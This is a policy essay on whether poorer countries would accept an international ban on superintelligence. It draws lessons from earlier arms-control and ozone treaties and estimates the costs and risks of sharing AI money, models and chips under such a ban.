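A race to superintelligence isn't inevitable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race would defeat its own purpose, and that the United States could keep a general technological lead without one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, depending on its capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the level of uncertainty. If the leading countries would stop racing for their own reasons, a poor country would get much of the protection without a treaty, so the treaty should get less credit for it.

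### Promises made before anyone wins

A promise to share could make the third baseline more likely. Bostrom (2017) listed credible commitments to share benefits and influence as one foundation for later cooperation on superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why states should make such commitments early. Before anyone knows who will win, a country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to share. The United States and China could therefore both gain by committing now to share.

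This reasoning works less well for Kenya. It has almost no chance of winning, so it can't offer Washington a share of its own victory in return and would have to offer something else, such as support for a treaty. A ban could make that support more valuable if the treaty required countries to agree on how to share the gains before lifting the ban. Kenya would lose that bargaining power if a two-state council could lift the ban by itself.

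Kenya would also have to trust the winner to keep its word. Forethought suggests that middle powers try to ensure that a superintelligence refuses to crush them, and that they build factories, chips and other things powerful AI needs. It also mentions putting data centres where other countries could easily attack them, so that the owner has a reason to honour the deal. Few poor countries could use any of these methods without strong allies.

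Doubts about the promise reduce its value. If the other state in the example thinks there is only an even chance of receiving 40 units instead of 10, its expected gain from success is 25 units, and its limit is 20% instead of 29%. A promise that everyone believes would bring the two states' interests closer together. If the leader gives up the 30 extra units from its own gain, its limit falls from 50% to about 41%, while the other state's rises from 9% to 29%. The promise gives the other state a better reason to accept the danger, but it doesn't make the superintelligence any safer.

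## How have states judged earlier bans that applied to everyone?

Other countries have wondered, as Kenya might, whether stronger states would keep a promise that came with a treaty. Over the past 60 years, governments have negotiated bans on nuclear test explosions, new material for nuclear bombs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and biological and chemical weapons. Each was meant to bind countries that started from very different positions. These cases show what weaker countries objected to, what stronger ones offered, and who signed in the end.

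A government that calls a treaty unfair may believe it, or may want a respectable reason to keep a weapon. Its motive can't be determined from its speeches alone. Its actions after its objection was met are better evidence, as are the actions of other governments that had the same grievance but less to lose.

### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as quoted in Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. The rule is the same for every party, but when negotiators finished the treaty in 1996, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and India one. A country can build a crude bomb without testing it, but more advanced designs need tests. The five nuclear-weapon states could keep their arsenals and what they had learned from some 2,000 explosions. They could also go on using computer simulations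 and subcritical tests, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without setting off a nuclear explosion.

India's chief negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 20 June 1996 that the draft nuclear test-ban treaty seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the needs of disarmament. She said India could not accept that some countries relied on nuclear weapons for their security while denying others that right. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) also records Iran's objection that a treaty was not comprehensive if it allowed simulations and subcritical tests. India wanted negotiators to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover laboratory tests.

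The nuclear powers offered very little in return. According to Mistry's *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), thirteen nonaligned and neutral countries asked for a preamble calling for talks on eliminating nuclear weapons within agreed time frames, but Britain, France and the United States refused. They had a practical case against a wider ban, because inspectors would struggle to detect a subcritical test inside a laboratory. The head of the American arms control agency also argued that maintaining old weapons is very different from confidently developing new ones. But India said it wanted a commitment that would start disarmament talks, even without a rigid timetable, and the nuclear powers didn't give it that commitment.

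The dispute became worse on 28 June, when the chairman of the talks added a clause that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear technology had ratified it. India was one of them, although it had announced eight days earlier that it would not sign. India called this clause its strongest objection. It proposed that any 65 ratifications be enough, which would have let the treaty take effect without India. The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, offered to assure India in writing that the clause did not allow sanctions against it. India's foreign minister replied that one country's assurance could not fix a treaty among many countries, and pointed out that the negotiators had changed the text to suit China but not India.

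India blocked the treaty in Geneva in August, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. India told the Assembly that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". The treaty is still not in force because India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it, and several others on the list of 44, including the United States and China, have never ratified it. It may have discouraged testing anyway, since only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon in the 25 years after 1998.

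The American ambassador to the talks, Stephen Ledogar, said that India only wanted to keep its nuclear option, and the United States called India "insincere", as RFE/RL (1996) reported. There is evidence on both sides, but India's position was long-standing. It had called for an end to testing in 1954 and had criticised the NPT as discriminatory since 1968. After blocking the treaty, it still offered to negotiate a test ban tied to the elimination of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations (1996).

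But India had demanded much less in 1994, according to Mistry's account of the negotiations. It did not make its support depend on disarmament, and it did not ask for a ban on subcritical tests, although Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria did. Its position hardened after May 1995, when NPT members made that treaty permanent without setting a date for disarmament. As late as March 1996, India said its security did not require nuclear weapons. In May it held an election in which opposing the test ban was popular, and in June it gave national security as a reason for refusing the ban.

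The best evidence is that India softened its position after testing nuclear weapons in May 1998. It immediately said it would consider accepting parts of the test ban, and by September its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, was talking about concluding negotiations on joining so that the treaty could take effect within a year. Nobody had changed the text or promised to disarm. If the treaty was unfair in 1996 to countries that had hardly tested, it was just as unfair to Indonesia in 1998, but India had removed its own disadvantage by testing. Other explanations are possible, since a different party governed India by then and the country faced sanctions over its tests. India did not sign the treaty in the end.

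Like India, Indonesia, Iran and Mexico had wanted more from the test ban treaty, but they signed it in 1996. They had already promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing not to test them. India had made no such promise and stood to lose its option to develop nuclear weapons. All four governments were probably sincere in calling the treaty unfair, but that complaint seems to have led to refusal mainly where a government also had a security interest in refusing.

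### New material for bombs

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are called fissile materials. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty that would ban making any more of them for weapons. The ban would apply to every country, but most of the nuclear powers prefer a version that leaves existing stocks alone.

Suppose one country has enough material for 300 bombs and has built 100, while its rival has enough for 100 and has built them all. After a ban on producing more material, the first country could still triple its arsenal, but its rival could build no more bombs. Pakistan fears something like this with India. In 2025 it said at the UN that a treaty that didn't cover existing stocks would be a "non-starter" because it would "perpetuate asymmetries". In another statement that year, Pakistan described such proposals as "cost-free for its proponents"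 and said that they disregarded the security needs of others.

Critics are largely right that a ban on producing fissile material for weapons would require its supporters to give up nothing. At the Conference on Disarmament's 2026 session, the American delegate pointed out that China was the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on such production, according to CISS (2026), a research institute in Islamabad. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have already stopped production because they have more than enough material.

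No one has offered Pakistan anything for accepting this. Under the mandate for the talks, agreed in 1995, governments may raise the question of stocks during the negotiations, but the treaty doesn't have to cover them. Pakistan has asked for a new mandate that would require it to, Sabah News reports. Pakistan also objects to the nuclear cooperation agreements and waivers that other countries have given India, according to Dawn. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rule against supplying states that refuse inspections of all their nuclear sites. India could then import uranium for its power stations, and Pakistan argues that this let India save its own uranium for bombs.

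The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2009 it agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on fissile material, but Pakistan blocked the talks, and they still have not started. Pakistan says it is wrong to blame one country, because the conference has no consensus on nuclear disarmament or its other main subjects either.

Pakistan says openly that its nuclear weapons are "solely guided by the imperatives of security and defence", and that India's larger conventional forces make it depend on them. Its complaints about fairness and security are both that the treaty would leave it permanently weaker than India. Still, demanding that the treaty include stocks may suit a government that doesn't want any treaty, because the nuclear powers are unlikely to agree. Nobody has yet tested whether Pakistan's demand is sincere by offering a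 treaty that covers both its stocks and India's.

### Refrigerators and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case in which poorer countries got something for accepting a worldwide ban. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, because they destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The original text required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs had ten more years to comply.

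India and China thought this was not enough. Rich countries had done most of the damage, their companies were developing the substitutes, and nearly every household there already had a refrigerator. At a conference in London in March 1989, the two countries asked industrialised countries to set up a fund to help them switch to more expensive chemicals, and suggested they could hardly sign without it, according to a news report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education (1989). India and China accounted for only about a tenth of the world's CFCs, but their use could grow enormously as their people became richer.

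Governments met again in London in June 1990. One developing country's delegate complained that his government had turned away investors because of its CFC quota, and that the treaty would hold poor countries to a level 70% below that of rich ones. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) also records a delegate's complaint that rich countries could pass laws to stop exports of harmful technology but claimed they couldn't guarantee exports of harmless technology.

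The rich countries agreed to stop using CFCs completely by 2000, and to create a Multilateral Fund with up to $240 million for its first three years. The Fund pays the extra costs a country incurs by complying with the treaty. If equipment for a refrigerator factory costs $1 million with CFCs and $1.3 million without them, the Fund would pay $300,000. Seven developed and seven developing countries sat on its first executive committee. In the amended treaty, the parties also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on whether they received the money and technology.

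Technology was harder to agree on than money. Companies that had paid for research into substitutes did not want to give the results to future competitors. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, demanded that rich countries either sell the technology or change their laws or patent rights. The final text called for transfers under "fair and most favourable conditions", which left much room for disagreement about the price.

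This changed both countries' positions. India's delegate said the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, but the new text met many of their concerns and she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate also promised to recommend ratification. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined in roughly the year after the London deal, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The treaty now has 198 parties, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

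The Fund's record is more mixed. By 1999 it had paid out $876 million to 110 developing countries, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. But *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India had expected about $2 billion and had received just over $10 million by mid-1995. Indian companies also couldn't get licences to make HFC-134a, a leading substitute for CFCs, which they needed to apply for money to convert their factories. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* calls this a "catch-22 situation". HFC-134a turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce it and similar chemicals, again with help from the Fund.

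Governments approved a record $965 million for the Fund for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier periods, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The treaty's experts had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. The Fund has lasted more than 35 years, but each new round depends on what donors are willing to pay.

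Some Indian critics thought the whole arrangement was wrong. India Environment Portal's *Selfish interests in the guise of altruism* argues that the companies that made CFCs should have been liable for the damage, as an oil company is for a spill, and that the Fund offered charity instead. On this view, poor countries gave up a strong legal claim in return for a small amount of aid.

India and China said what they wanted, got much of it and joined, so their objection was at least not an excuse to refuse any offer. Their demand that the countries that caused the problem pay for it was about both fairness and money, though they may have cared more about the money. The Fund was not the only reason for the treaty's success. Between 1987 and 1990 scientists found that the damage was worse than they had thought, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. *Why the Montreal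 Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes much of the treaty's success to the Fund and technology transfer, but warns against expecting the same results elsewhere. One large donor similarly said in London that the programme should not be a precedent for other negotiations.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) require every party, including states that already had the weapons, to destroy what it has and never make more. But the leading states kept their pharmaceutical and chemical industries, which use much of the same equipment. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow anthrax, and a solvent used in ballpoint ink can be turned into mustard gas.

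Poorer countries wanted assurance that the bans would not become an excuse to keep them out of these industries. Article X of the biological convention therefore promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the chemical convention bars parties from keeping restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and "restrict or impede trade" in chemicals for peaceful uses. But both conventions forbid parties to help anyone make the banned weapons. A government that refuses to sell another a fermentation tank can therefore cite this prohibition, even as the buyer accuses it of breaking its promise.

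Most of the argument has been about the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries that agree on which chemicals, germs and equipment need an export licence. They formed it in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies. Iran became one of the group's strongest critics. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other nonaligned countries argue that a state that has accepted the bans should not face extra controls drawn up by a group it doesn't belong to. The group's members answer that they refuse few sales and that the conventions require them to be careful.

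In August 1992, as governments were finishing the chemical convention, the Australia Group's members said they would review their export controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied. That helped reassure developing countries, but the group still exists, and its control lists have grown. In 2011 the convention's parties agreed on a framework for cooperation under Article XI. The framework mainly supports training, laboratories and scientific exchanges, and it didn't settle the dispute over export controls.

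The biological convention has made even less progress. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly because it thought the text could weaken export controls. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, whose tasks included designing a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. A session in December 2024 ended without agreement to create the mechanism. The parties have had a right to the fullest possible exchange for half a century, but the convention still has nothing comparable to the Montreal Protocol's Fund.

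Nearly every country has joined both conventions anyway. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons in 2023, though some states may have kept undeclared ones. Compliance with the biological convention is harder to judge because the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

A country could call export controls discriminatory whether it secretly wanted chemical weapons or only wanted cheaper pesticides, so the complaint may or may not be a cover. India criticised export-control groups from outside for many years, then joined one of them, the Australia Group, in 2018. It may have changed its mind about controls as its own industry grew, or it may have objected mainly to being left out. The dispute over controls hasn't kept many countries from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.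 Egypt, one of the few still outside it, objects instead that Israel has nuclear weapons and won't join the NPT.

### How well do these cases fit superintelligence?

The next table compares the older bans with a ban on superintelligence alone and with the MIRI draft.

| Rule | Has anyone done what it forbids? | What the leading states keep | What others get in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Yes, about 2,000 times | Weapons, test data and laboratory tests | General words about disarmament |
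| Ban on new fissile material | Yes | Existing stocks | Nothing so far |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Companies and patents for substitutes | More time, money and some technology |
| Biological and chemical conventions | Yes, but they had to destroy the weapons | Drug and chemical industries | A promise of exchange, with no fixed sum |
| Ban on superintelligence alone | No | Chips, researchers and all existing AI | No promise in the *Statement on Superintelligence* |
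| MIRI draft | Yes, for training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Existing models and chips | A mention of benefits in the preamble |

A ban that left all AI below the threshold in place would most resemble the biological and chemical conventions. Every country would give up the same thing completely, and the leading states would keep a lawful industry close to the forbidden one. If that comparison holds, few countries would refuse to sign, but they would argue for a long time afterwards about access. For example, Malaysia's government could ask for chips, the supplier could object that they might help someone build superintelligence, and both could cite the treaty. The MIRI draft's presumption in favour of chip sales between parties would help a little, but governments have long argued over a similar rule in Article XI.

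The MIRI draft is closer to the ban on new fissile material, because it would stop production but leave existing stocks in place. Grandfathered models also resemble data from old nuclear tests, because they would stay useful after the treaty banned producing more in the same way. A Kenyan negotiator could raise many of the objections that Ghose raised in 1996.

Plutonium, however, lasts for thousands of years, so a stock of it keeps its value far longer than a stock of AI chips. Giving Pakistan plutonium to make the treaty fair would also be absurd, whereas an American company could give Kenya a copy of a safe model and still have its own. Sharing a model that could help someone build weapons or superintelligence would be more like sharing plutonium.

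The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is closer to a ban on superintelligence than the other older bans, which covered things somebody already had or had used. It forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which no country had done, and it let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their rockets and missiles. It also calls for space exploration to benefit all countries but sets aside no money for that. Most countries joined, which suggests that they don't mind giving up something nobody has. But they gave up much less than they might by forgoing a safe superintelligence, which could bring benefits such as a cure for malaria.

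The ozone case also depended on bargaining power that most states without frontier AI lack. Rich countries needed India and China to take part, because a billion new refrigerators full of CFCs could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. Malawi can't make a similar threat to build a superintelligence, but some other states have a degree of leverage. India or the United Arab Emirates could make a weaker threat, to host large data centres outside the treaty, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold its cooperation on chipmaking machines.

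Malawi might still gain from a bargain that stronger countries struck. India and China won a rule that covered developing countries generally, and the Fund is now helping 127 of them deal with old stocks of harmful gases, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But strong countries sometimes bargain only for themselves, as India did in 2008 when it obtained an exemption from nuclear exporters that covered no other country. If India demanded chips in exchange for supporting a ban on superintelligence, it could ask for a fund that any poor country could use, or for a deal only for itself.

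It also matters whether money can make up for the loss. Rich countries could pay for a new refrigerator factory, and once they agreed to pay, India and China stopped refusing. But no one found a payment that would make India or Pakistan feel safe next to a better-armed rival. Under a superintelligence ban, money could make up for at least some of what Malawi would lose. India would also have to consider its security, because China could keep a much larger stock of chips and stronger models, and a fund might do nothing about that.

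These cases are too few to support a general rule, and India took part in all of them, with a leading role in two. Many things changed at once in each negotiation, so nobody can know whether China would have joined if the London meeting had not produced the Fund. The cases also exclude bans that governments never proposed because they expected others to reject them. A signature also doesn't show that a government thought the treaty was fair. Indonesia signed the test ban after failing to get laboratory tests included, which shows that it preferred this treaty to none. It might have made the same choice if the treaty had been much fairer or much worse.

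## What could be shared under a ban, and what would it cost?

When rich countries agreed to help India and China give up CFCs, they knew what to pay for, such as the cost of switching a refrigerator factory to other chemicals. A country that gives up superintelligence has no similar expense, so governments that wanted to make a ban easier for poorer countries would first have to decide what to give them.

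*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. The main options it describes are for governments or companies to share money, access to AI systems, or the resources used to make them, such as chips, data and trained people. The report covers AI in general, and some of its options would work differently, or not at all, under a ban.

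### Money without a windfall

Money is the most direct way to make up for lost income. If foreign companies automate the call-centre work that a country sells abroad, cash transfers can cover the former workers' rent, which a free chatbot can't do. A government can also choose to spend the money on chips or, if it needs them more, on power lines.

One well-developed plan is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. Companies would sign before they were that rich, when the promise cost them little. Under a ban, no company would earn profits from superintelligence, so the clause would probably never trigger any payments. The money to share would have to come from the AI that the ban still allows, which companies already sell.

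Another design that Dennis and colleagues discuss would suit a ban better. A public fund would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain, from chipmakers to model developers, and pay the dividends to other countries. The fund would earn most when AI companies prospered, which is probably also when AI would disrupt the most jobs. But some investors hold these shares because they hope for superintelligence, so announcing a ban could lower share prices, and a fund that had already bought shares would lose money.

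A tax would be simpler. A 1% tax would raise $1 billion for every $100 billion of annual AI profits. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has about a third of that per year on average in its 2024–2026 budget, its largest ever. But rich governments might keep the proceeds. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Companies can also abandon plans to share their profits. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop that arrangement.

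If the money did arrive, somebody would have to decide who received it. Donors who pay citizens directly are deciding how to divide money inside another country, and if they pay the government instead, officials may keep it. Money also does little to reduce dependence, because a country with enough money still can't buy chips from a supplier that refuses to sell.

### Access to the models that remain

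A clinic worried about losing useful services needs access to AI systems more than shares in AI companies. The MIRI draft and a ban limited to superintelligence would both let today's models keep running, so companies could continue to offer them, and a treaty could require companies to offer some of them at low prices.

In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues point out that a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft already vary their prices by country. Donors could also subsidise AI for lower-income countries, as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. For example, a health ministry might choose a model that reads X-rays, and donors would pay the company a fixed fee per scan for ten years. A discount for named clinics would be harder to abuse than one for a whole country,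 because customers in rich countries can disguise their location online.

Research could also make models cheaper to run, but a ban might prevent this. The companion treaty text on Yudkowsky and Soares's website would forbid such research. More efficient computing can speed up frontier development as well as lower users' bills, which is a reason for caution. But people with little money would gain the most from lower running costs, so blocking this research would strengthen the case for subsidising their use of models.

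Cheap access doesn't help people who can't get online. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. One study there found that 47% of city residents but only 12% of rural residents had access. A subsidised model might therefore first reach people in Nairobi who were already doing fairly well. Everyone it reached would still be a customer of a foreign company, a role that Congo's foreign minister rejected at the Security Council.

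### Chips, data and trained people

A country that wants to depend less on foreign companies needs the means to build AI itself. Dennis and colleagues list computing power, skilled people, data and information about training methods. A ban only on superintelligence would let countries share all of these, at least for AI below the threshold. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly recommends controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would make the algorithms hard to share.

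Under either kind of ban, countries could share a pool of chips, much as many countries jointly fund CERN, the European physics laboratory. Five East African states could own a data centre together, and universities and companies from each would apply for time on it. Dennis and colleagues want the intended users to help set the rules for who gets time. The company in Nairobi could then train up to the legal limit without buying its own chips, and inspectors could watch one large site more easily than many small ones. Donors could instead give out credits for renting chips over the internet, which are easier to adjust but also easier to cancel.

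Countries gain little from chips without people who know how to use them. Training programmes can help, but graduates also need jobs at home. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. Data might bring in some money for training and jobs. A public trust could collect recordings of a country's languages, license them to AI developers and receive part of what the developers earn.

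Even a large gift of chips would not end a country's dependence for long, because the chips would need replacing within a few years. Making its own chips would solve that problem, but few countries have the money and expertise to start from nothing. Dennis and colleagues think packaging chips or running data centres would be a more realistic way into the industry.

### What 50 data centres would cost

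Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, the chips for a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $310 million, and the chips for 50 such facilities would cost about $16 billion. That is about 2% of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The Paris Peace Forum puts the cost of the European Union's own AI factories and planned "gigafactories" higher, at more than €20 billion.

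The $16 billion leaves out power, buildings and staff, which might be harder to provide than the chips in a country where the electricity fails every day. It also covers only the first set of chips. If a fifth wore out each year, replacing them at the same price would cost about $3.1 billion annually, nearly ten times the Multilateral Fund's average yearly budget.

The 50 facilities would hold 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world total that Stanford reported. If a treaty let that total grow by 5% a year, the facilities would use up seven months of that growth. Competition from other buyers would probably raise the price of chips. At double the 2025 price, the first set of chips would cost $31 billion.

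A poor country's government might reasonably think that its share would do more good if spent on food, schools or electricity than on a data centre. The sum would be small, though. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and $16 billion divided among them would be a one-time payment of about $22 each.

### What donors have promised so far

Existing programmes are much smaller than this. Nearly all the figures in the table come from Dennis and colleagues, and the European figure comes from the Paris Peace Forum.

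| Programme | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (United States, 2024) | $100 million | A pledge for skills and access in developing countries |
| AI for development in Africa (Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023) | £80 million, about $100 million | A funding commitment |
| Export-Import Bank of the United States | Nearly $8 million | Financing authorised between January 2020 and September 2023 for countries buying American AI |
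| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya | $1 billion | An announced digital programme, of which AI is only a part |
| European Union AI factories and planned gigafactories | More than €20 billion | Computing capacity for Europe itself |

These amounts are promises, authorisations and plans. Donors may have paid much less, as India found in the early years of the ozone fund.

Even if donors paid everything in the first three rows, the total would be about $208 million, enough for two-thirds of the chips in one of the 50 facilities. The true total may be lower, since the United States contributes to both of the larger programmes and the table could count some of its money twice. The Export-Import Bank exists to help American companies sell abroad, so its financing is partly a subsidy to the seller. Microsoft and G42 are also looking for customers. Kenya can still benefit from their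 investment, but it can't count on them to build where they don't expect a profit.

Most public spending on shared AI computing is domestic. The United States and Britain have programmes that give their own researchers computing power, and the European Union has built supercomputers. Dennis and colleagues conclude that no existing initiative is large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme for sharing AI's benefits.

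### Would sharing work?

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant, intractable, risky, constrained by geopolitics or open to coercion. A ban would ease some of these problems and make others worse.

AI has largely spread by itself, which could make a sharing programme redundant. The price of using a model of a given quality has fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. But those trends depend partly on better methods and more chips, which a strict ban would hold back. Price also remains a barrier. In early 2025, a month's moderate use of a leading model by a software developer cost about $18, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. So a sensible programme would leave well-off users in São Paulo to the market and spend its money where companies see no customers, such as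 villages without electricity.

The scheme might also be unworkable, because it asks companies and governments to pay for something that mostly helps others. Dennis and colleagues note that a leading developer might spend $1 billion on computing power for a single training run by 2027, and would be reluctant to give away money it needed for the next one. A ban on large training runs would remove that reason to keep the money. It could also give leading states a reason to pay countries whose cooperation they needed, such as the Netherlands.

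Another risk is that wider access would help more people develop biological weapons or carry out mass surveillance. Donors can limit this risk by starting with narrow tools, such as models that read X-rays or spot crop disease, which are difficult to turn into weapons. Cloud companies could check how customers use shared chips and offer general-purpose models through a monitored service instead of handing over the weights. Dennis and colleagues also worry that more developers would mean more pressure to skip safety tests. A ban that worked would reduce that pressure, because nobody could win by training the largest model.

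Geopolitics limits what the leading states are willing to share. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips, and it would still have military reasons to do so under a ban, because ordinary AI can help an army. But rivals do share information when it protects them both. The United States gives other governments, including China, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. AI that detects disease outbreaks or defends computer networks might be shared for the same reason.

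Rivalry can also give poorer countries bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India could demand access on its own terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. But they expect benefit-sharing as it stands to strengthen the United States and China more than anyone else. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually have not received the resulting products.

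Coercion is the hardest of these problems to solve. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The MIRI draft would put countries that refused to sign in roughly this position. A state could also share AI generously, then threaten to take it away once hospitals and schools relied on it. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7 group of rich democracies to set up enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. That would be a good start, but the guarantees would not bind China, and Malawi could probably do little if the United States broke one. Using several suppliers, or keeping a copy of the model at home, would give a country more practical protection.

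### Chips at home or a service from abroad

A supplier can cut a country off without meaning to coerce it. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., and Fortune (2026) reported that it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, late the same day.

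The government feared that users could get around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with cyberattacks, though Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. They lasted 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks. MLex (2026) reports that American organisations could then use Mythos 5, but Anthropic still had to work with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

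The order's stated reason was security, and it asked nothing of foreign governments, so it is weak evidence that the United States would use access as a threat. But it is strong evidence that foreign users can lose a service within hours through a decision they have no part in. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the disruption because customers could switch to an older one.

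A country that owned its chips and ran its own copy of a model would not face this danger. But under a ban, somebody could use any large collection of chips to break the treaty. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and Grok 4's training total in about 19 months. The 50 facilities in the cost example would therefore give inspectors 50 more sites to watch, perhaps in 50 more countries. Most of those countries would not want to build superintelligence, but a coup or a theft could give someone else control of the chips.

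Remote access avoids most of this, because a user who sends questions to a model in California can't use the chips it runs on to train another model. Remote access is therefore the safest way to share AI under a ban, but it is also the easiest to withdraw. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compromise, though it was designed for an American-led alliance rather than a ban. A licensed organisation in each participating country would hold a copy of the model and sell access to local users. Monitors would check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes, much as inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear fuel.

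| Way of sharing a model | Who can cut off access | If the model proves dangerous | What the country needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run from abroad | The owner or its government, within hours | The owner can change it or switch it off | Internet access |
| Copy held by a licensed local organisation | The organisation or its own government | The licence holder has to act, and inspectors can check | Chips, secure buildings and skilled staff |
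| Open model | Nobody, once people have downloaded it | Nobody can recall every copy | Its own or rented chips |

The licensed copy gives a country much of the security of ownership, but the country would still need chips to run the model, and inspectors would have to confirm that those chips were not also training a new one. Open models give the most independence, which also makes them the riskiest to release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends weighing the benefits of openness, including wider access in developing regions, against the extra risk of releasing each model. Under a ban, that test would favour releasing older models that are no more capable than ones people can already download. A company that has stopped selling an old model would also lose little by publishing it.

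### Sharing under conditions of safety

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety" (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, 2025). Its framework combines the redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and training. It also includes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, which GovAI's three forms do not. Under this definition, giving a country a model that could help it make a biological weapon wouldn't count as benefit-sharing.

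*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposals for the February 2026 AI summit in India, shows what such conditions might look like. It recommends public AI infrastructure, with models, data and computing credits that countries could adapt for health, farming and schools. Safety and consent standards would apply from the start. Licences could widen access to companies' closed models while forbidding certain uses. Research teams led by people from developing countries would review the benefits and harms of AI after its release, since problems such as disinformation and exploitative data work often go unrecorded in those countries.

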